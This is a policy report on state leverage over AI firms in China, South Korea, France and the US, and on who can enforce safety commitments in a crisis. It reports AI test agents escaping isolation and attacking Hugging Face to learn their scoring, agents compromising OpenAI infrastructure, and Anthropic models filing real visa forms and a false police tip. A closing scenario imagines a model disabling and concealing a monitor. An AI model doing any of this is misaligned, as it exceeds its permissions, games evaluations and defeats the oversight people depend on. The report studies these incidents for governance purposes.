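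By the time China blocked Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus, the deal had closed and Meta had merged Manus into its operations (O'Melveny, 2026). Manus had moved to Singapore, but that had not taken its founders out of China. Meta was also exposed to pressure from Beijing, since advertisers based in China had brought it more than $18 billion in 2024. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that observers saw the order as both a warning to other founders and a bargaining chip before a summit between Xi and Trump. If it was a bargaining chip, Beijing was treating a private startup as a state asset.

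### What would make Beijing go further

The Cairo Review essay lists five conditions under which Beijing might take harder measures:

- A company or model becomes indispensable and resists official guidance, especially on military or security matters.
- A model causes a serious incident, such as a major cyberattack, help with a biological weapon or social unrest.
- War or an acute crisis breaks out, for instance over Taiwan.
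- American companies cross a dangerous threshold while China still relies on private firms with different priorities.
- Officials lose control over computing power because companies use foreign data centres, cloud services or investors.

Even then, according to the essay, Beijing would probably start with tighter licensing, compulsory government access to models and limits on foreign use, and would expropriate a company only if those measures failed.

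As with the triggers the essay gives for Washington, some of these conditions are hard to distinguish from what has already happened. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres to gain access to Nvidia chips. Beijing seems to have tolerated this. The fourth condition was arguably close to being met in spring 2026, when Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for general release. The reported travel limits followed in May, though nobody has shown that one caused the other.

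### Military work, known and unknown

The same essay says there is no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in China's military industry, while Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China. On the public record, American AI companies do more for their armed forces than Chinese ones do.

American officials have accused three Chinese AI companies of helping China's military. In January 2025 the Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu, a Beijing developer, saying it had helped modernise the military, which Zhipu denied. That June an unnamed official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported military and intelligence work, but the public evidence was thin. In November 2025 Alibaba rejected a similar accusation made in a White House memo.

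Chinese forces use these companies' models. Reuters found a dozen military procurement notices from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek, and a state arms maker has shown a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek's model. But DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the army can download a model without telling the company. These cases are therefore not evidence that DeepSeek agreed to help. As with Huawei, there is no documented order that an AI company obeyed or refused, but the lack of one proves little.

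### South Korea's contest

South Korea's government publicly picked its AI champions and has since dropped several of them. In August 2025 it gave applicants credit for building models in-house and sharing them openly, according to The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*. It wanted models at least 95% as good as the world's best and planned to cut one of the five teams every six months until two remained.

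The first evaluation, in January 2026, removed two teams, NC AI and Naver Cloud. Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company, failed a rule on originality because it had used components trained by Alibaba. The ministry then opened a place for a new team and let the removed teams apply for it. Naver declined, and a startup called Motif got the place.

Motif was eliminated from South Korea's national AI contest in August, although Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI* that its model ranked tenth in the world on a widely used index, the best result from any country except the United States and China. That index counted for only 25 of the 100 points. The rest came from a Korean benchmark, ten outside experts, 49 startup heads and 185 members of the public. 서 (2026) notes in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* that Upstage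 advanced without leading in any of the five published categories. The ministry praised Upstage's links with a Korean web portal and a Korean chip designer. In this contest, a national champion is a company that suits the government's industrial plans, which may not be the best developer.

The government has also changed what it offers the companies. By September 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had said that the evaluation system lagged behind global standards, and the ministry was planning its separate frontier project. Bae told parliament that officials had first considered giving that project to the two eventual winners (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*). They decided that handing more than 10,000 processors to so few companies would look like favouritism, so they chose to hold a new competition and buy shares instead of making grants. Bae's deputy said in an interview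 that the ministry had not settled whether the winners would get the support it originally planned (transcribed in 안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*).

Companies had spent a year meeting criteria that the ministry could still rewrite, a residual right of control in Grossman and Hart's terms. An opposition lawmaker, Park Jeong-ha, has raised the opposite worry, that a new company with 16 trillion won of public and private capital could become a privileged monopoly. The ministry also enforces South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, so it will regulate companies in which the state holds shares.

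### France and Mistral

France doesn't have a comparable group of companies to choose from. Its hopes rest mostly on Mistral, which three French researchers founded in 2023. The state has an indirect stake through Bpifrance, a public investment bank. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* announces a €3 billion round led by Samsung, with ASML, Nvidia, BlackRock and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg among the investors. The French government is one small shareholder among many, so its stake doesn't let it give Mistral orders.

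Mistral has influenced the French state at least as clearly as the state has influenced Mistral. In November 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. Mistral was lobbying for the same position, and Cédric O, one of its advisers and shareholders, had been France's digital minister until 2022. The final law kept binding rules but treated openly published models more lightly. Two months after negotiators agreed on it, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which embarrassed officials who had defended it as Europe's independent alternative. French officials had their own reasons to want light rules, so the episode doesn't prove that Mistral controlled their position, but it does show that they helped the company without getting a promise that it would stay independent.

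In January 2026 France's defence ministry announced a framework agreement that lets its forces and several public research bodies use Mistral's models, with the ministry's own AI agency in charge (The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026)). Mistral said the systems would run on France's own infrastructure, so the company probably can't switch them off, just as Anthropic couldn't switch off Claude at the Pentagon. No dispute over forbidden uses has become public.

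France could easily find better models than Mistral's, which lag behind the best American and Chinese ones, but it would struggle to find another supplier outside Washington's reach. The American order of June 2026 against Anthropic's foreign users made that independence more valuable. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, denies that the company is President Macron's "personal project" and expects support whoever wins the presidential election in April 2027, according to eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026). A win by Marine Le Pen, who leads the polls, could test that expectation.

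### What each state can ask for in return

| Country | What the state gives | What it can ask for | What a company can do if it objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Cheap power, computing, contracts and permission to operate | Content controls, Chinese chips, limits on staff travel, no sale to foreigners | Argue in private or comply slowly, with little help from the courts |
| South Korea | Processors, data and share capital | Models built from scratch and shared, regular evaluations, matching private money | Leave the contest and do without the support |
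| France | Military contracts, some investment and diplomatic backing | Systems on French infrastructure, and a veto over some foreign takeovers | Decline a contract and sell elsewhere |

These companies are hard to classify as a whole as either state instruments or autonomous businesses. The Chinese government controls whether a developer may sell itself to foreigners, and often which chips it buys, but the companies still largely decide how to design their models and whether to publish the weights. South Korea's ministry shapes what its champions train because it pays for the training, but the contest gives it no power over a company that has left. Mistral looks the most autonomous, though it has not yet publicly refused the French state anything.

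How easily a government can replace a company explains the difference between South Korea and France fairly well. Seoul could drop the country's largest internet company because others were waiting to take its place, whereas a French threat to abandon Mistral would be hard to believe. China is a poor test of this explanation because Beijing has both the legal power to command companies and several rivals to choose from, and either could account for its success in controlling them. DeepSeek's return to Nvidia chips suggests that even in China a company can bargain when officials badly want its next model.

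Naver's decision not to reapply is the clearest public refusal in the three countries, and the company lost little by it. It gave up a share of the state's processors but kept its search engine, its cloud business and its own models. ByteDance would have lost far more by ignoring the instruction about Nvidia's chip.

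## Who could enforce or undermine safety commitments in a crisis

Naver and ByteDance had time to work out the consequences of refusing. In a crisis, an AI company may have a day or two, and officials who normally ignore its safety policy may care about it a great deal. A crisis means a war, a sudden jump in a model's dangerous abilities, or an AI system acting outside its operator's control. In a war, officials want the best model quickly, while a system out of control makes them want to switch it off. A jump in dangerous abilities can make them want both, because a model that can break into most networks would be useful to them but dangerous if a rival had it.

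### Four things that can happen to a commitment

A government may make a company keep its safety commitments, but only if officials learn of the breach, have a legal power that covers it, and can use that power without losing something they need. The FAA met all three conditions when it limited Boeing's production of 737 MAX aircraft. With AI, learning of the breach is probably the hardest part, because the evidence is on the company's own computers.

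A government may instead make the company break its promise, as the Pentagon tried with Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The bargaining model suggests this is more likely to work if another supplier is ready and judges defer to the executive. It also helps if the company can concede in secret, because staff and customers can't punish a concession they don't know about.

The company may also break the promise itself without the government stepping in. This requires no deal between them, only a commercial reason for the company to cut corners and a reason for officials not to ask questions. Officials may depend on the product, worry about falling behind China, or lack engineers who could spot the problem.

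Finally, the company and the government may agree to drop the promise. They will do so when both gain and nobody else has a legal right to object. Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons, which it deleted in February 2025, was only a published policy, so nobody could enforce it. This outcome is the hardest to prevent because the two parties with the most power to object have agreed to it.

### What the companies now promise

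The largest developers have all rewritten their safety frameworks since 2025. These documents set out which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

| Date | Company | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | It describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they achieve little if only one company adopts them. |
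| April 2025 | OpenAI | It may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | It narrows a security standard to leave out some insiders, then applies that standard to a model for the first time. |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | It adds harmful manipulation, and models that might resist human control, to the risks it covers. |
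| February 2026 | Anthropic | It drops its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fall short, and promises regular public reports on risk. |

Some of these changes add protection, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's relax the company's obligations when its competitors are less careful. A crisis could therefore weaken a commitment without anyone breaking it. If a rival released a dangerous model during a war, OpenAI could lower its own safeguards under its own rules. It has promised to announce any such change and to check that it doesn't add much to the overall risk.

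Anthropic's change matters most because its promise to pause had been the strictest in the industry. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that it would not have helped anyone for the company to stop on its own. Anthropic published the new policy on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. The policy didn't cover the two limits that the Pentagon wanted removed, so competition seems to explain the change better than government pressure does, although the timing looks suspicious.

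### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700, without being told to, joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

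OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, ten days after the attack began. Hugging Face investigated its own systems and found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The damage was small, but the incident is a real example of AI systems acting outside their operator's control. One of the outside investigators called it "a major warning shot" on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence.

OpenAI carried out the main investigation itself. It also invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, who spent six days at its offices over three visits. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The dates OpenAI let the investigators examine excluded earlier incidents during training and a later episode in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information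 from the report.

OpenAI was more open than these terms required. It twice invited the investigators back to fill gaps and gave them more than a thousand complete transcripts. METR said that, except where its report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. But METR also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected its judgment calls in drafting and editing, a problem for any inspector who needs an invitation.

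A commenter on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates air crashes, and suggested that Congress require this after serious incidents. METR also asked for more access, including interviews with staff, the ability to run the models involved, and searches of the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

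### The Super Intelligence Force

Washington responded with general measures, including the voluntary White House accord of 29 September, instead of action against OpenAI. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the accord's signatories include six developers and that officials may let them set up a self-regulatory body for safety standards. Trump has called the accord "morally binding".

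On 4 October, Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026) and has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

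*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the force first acted after a much smaller incident than the one at Hugging Face. An Anthropic model was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's real website. Another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. After Anthropic reported the incidents on 8 and 9 October, the force's leaders said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". But they named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

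A week later, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published more detailed advice, which they called voluntary. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without instructions from anyone, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The break-in at Hugging Face clearly meets this definition, but a user's successful jailbreak does not. The agencies advise companies to preserve evidence, notify the government and share information about near-misses. A company can stay silent without facing a stated penalty, because the earlier demand included none and the advice is voluntary.

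Companies also have good reasons to report as little as they can. A prosecutor may learn from a candid report what engineers knew and when, as Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Michael, the official designing the reporting system, wrote the memo behind Anthropic's supply-chain designation. A company in a contract dispute with the Pentagon might hesitate to send him an account of its worst mistakes. Detection can also be slow. The false murder tip dates from July, but Anthropic found it only in late September.

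The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it until mid-February 2027 to work out how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on cyberattacks, biological risks, and control of AI models. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account cited in Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

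Its members also disagree. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have encouraged some oversight, while Michael is wary of anything that slows development. The force could still matter in a crisis because several of its members run agencies with real powers. The FTC, for example, can sue companies that deceive consumers, and false safety claims could count as deception.

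### Why California sued

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into OpenAI in September, served a subpoena on the 30th, and sued on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled people about its safety practices. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

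One allegation in the complaint shows why the power to demand evidence matters. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). This is the state's account, and no court has tested it. The incidents may also vary widely in seriousness. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports and that every major AI company faces the same challenge (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

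Bonta relied on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so he doesn't have to show that OpenAI broke a rule written for AI. The fines are small, at $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the fines would total $400,000. Counting each user whom OpenAI misled would produce a far larger sum. But the bigger threat is the court order Bonta wants, which would make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

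OpenAI's own proposals would have covered less of the attack on Hugging Face. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which OpenAI published seven weeks before it announced the break-in, asks Congress to require reports of serious incidents involving "deployed models", but many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test. OpenAI also wants federal law to replace state laws on the same frontier risks. Bonta's suit might survive such a law because it rests on general statutes, but OpenAI's lawyers would have a strong reason to argue otherwise.

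### Who else can hold a company to its word

Judges can act within weeks when someone with a right to sue asks them to. Anthropic won its first order against the Pentagon 17 days after filing. But a member of the public usually can't sue to enforce a company's voluntary safety framework, and a court can't order a company to keep a promise it has already withdrawn. The Washington appeals court refused to suspend one of Anthropic's designations during a war, which suggests that judges would be reluctant to override the military.

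US state attorneys general don't answer to the president. California has pressed OpenAI, and a coalition of states has demanded information from the company, as Pennsylvania's attorney general announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's frontier AI law also lets the state seek up to $1 million for each violation. However, states can't direct the armed forces, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Defense Production Act also protects companies from damages and penalties for complying with orders under it, so a federal order could remove much of a state's leverage.

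Embedded evaluators can see much more than a state can. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which can publish their findings, although OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays. Bank examiners have more power, because they work for regulators that can order changes at a bank or close it. METR can warn people, but it can't stop a release, and a company can decline to renew its access.

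Cloud providers could cut off a developer's computing power within minutes, which no evaluator could do, but they have little reason to. The developer is a large customer and sometimes an investment. The provider may also have its own defence contracts, and the government can give it priority orders. Amazon's reported warning about Fable shows that a cloud provider's most practical option is probably to warn an official, which helps only if the official wants the commitment kept.

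Staff have more power than most outsiders, but they don't always use it to promote caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. California protects employees who work on safety and report serious dangers, but that protection is less useful to someone who depends on a federal visa. Anthropic has warned investors that its policy positions could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel" (Rahman 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*). Anyone who leaks classified information also risks prison.

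Investors may become more important because Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public. Kupor and other officials think audits and direct reports to company boards will discipline companies because misleading shareholders breaks securities law. That might make managers more careful about what they say. But shareholders sue after losing money, often years later, and many would prefer an early release to an expensive delay. Securities law also prohibits false statements about safety, but a company that openly abandons a safeguard may not have made one.

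### Why companies can't easily slow down together

A company that keeps a safety commitment may lose customers to one that doesn't, so the companies might want to slow down together. American antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back better products reduces competition. Customers who win an antitrust suit can recover three times their losses.

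Antitrust law may not excuse an agreement between AI companies just because its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the association couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to pause because racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument.

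Exchanging safety information is less risky than agreeing on a pause, but *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that companies could still breach antitrust law by doing it directly, and suggests using a government or private intermediary. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, and Altman replied that safety work need not wait for one. Both may have been right, since companies can probably compare test methods today but would take a serious legal risk by agreeing on when to stop training. OpenAI had itself asked in June for "legal certainty" about working with rivals on safety.

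Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, the Associated Press reported, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The claim looks weak if public remarks are the main evidence, because rivals can hold the same opinion without agreeing to act on it. The lawsuit may still discourage executives from discussing a pause. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about AI in November, most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

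The White House accord probably doesn't solve the antitrust problem. In 1940, the Supreme Court said that officials' informal approval would not have given oil companies immunity for their joint buying scheme. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act provides a formal route. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Unlike most of the act, this section doesn't expire. But the attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work, and the government must supervise the companies' meetings. Companies can't use it to slow down against the president's wishes, and it can't bind their rivals in China.

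### A failed test in the first week of a war

This scenario involves a fictional war and a fictional California company. The company has built a new model that is much better than its last one at hacking and planning military operations. The Pentagon already uses the old model. The company's framework forbids deploying a model that evades its monitors until engineers fix the problem. The legal powers are those of December 2026, assuming Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act.

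Suppose war breaks out on a Monday, and that evening testers find that the new model has disabled a monitor and hidden what it did. Nobody could stop managers from telling officials within an hour, but nobody outside the company could force them to. The Super Intelligence Force expects an immediate report but has named no penalty for failing to make one. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, but its definition of such an incident excludes deception that a company's own test was designed to provoke. Embedded evaluators might already know about the failure.

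In one scenario, a Pentagon official phones an AI company to ask for its new model. The chief executive can agree the same day unless the board objects. The company's safety framework says it won't "deploy" the model, but doesn't say whether that includes giving a copy to one military customer. The company wrote the framework, so it decides what the word means, and no outsider can block its decision.

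On Wednesday, the Commerce Department learns of the test and forbids the company to give foreigners access. Going by the Fable order, the company could switch off outside access within hours. A judge could lift the restriction, but probably not for weeks. The Commerce Department has now enforced the company's commitment towards the public, while the Pentagon still wants the company to break it.

If an AI company refuses the Pentagon, the defence secretary can turn within days to a rival whose model is already on classified networks, and then only that rival can refuse. He can also issue a priority order for the first company's new model. Under Commerce Department rules, a supplier has ten working days to accept or reject the most urgent type of order, though officials can set a shorter deadline in some emergencies. The supplier may reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms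 of sale, but no court has decided whether a safety condition counts as one. A judge could suspend the order, but a 17-day wait would be long in a war.

On Friday, the evaluators want to publish a warning. They could do so within days, after the company has checked it for confidential information. Officials can't stop them from describing the test, but they could classify details of the military's plans for the model. The evaluators have no power to stop the model.

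On Saturday, several engineers refuse to install the model, and two resign. Their managers can reassign the work by Monday unless too many others refuse too. The cloud provider could also decline to host the model, but the Pentagon could then send the provider a priority order as well.

On Sunday, the company and the Pentagon compromise. The military can use the model only for planning, with extra monitoring, and the company adds an exception for national emergencies to its framework. Managers can make that change in an afternoon, and nobody can block it in advance. California requires the company to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Attorney General Rob Bonta could sue if the company had lied about any of this, but he took almost four months to sue OpenAI after it announced the break-in.

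By the end of the week, the company and the government have agreed to drop the commitment. Nobody has clearly broken a law, and most of the people who might have objected either found out too late or could only complain. The outcome might have been different if the model had disabled a monitor on the Pentagon's network, because the military would have had its own reason to keep the model switched off. A law could also give officials outside the Pentagon the test results on Monday and the power to suspend the model that night, but they would still have to be willing to use that power during a war.
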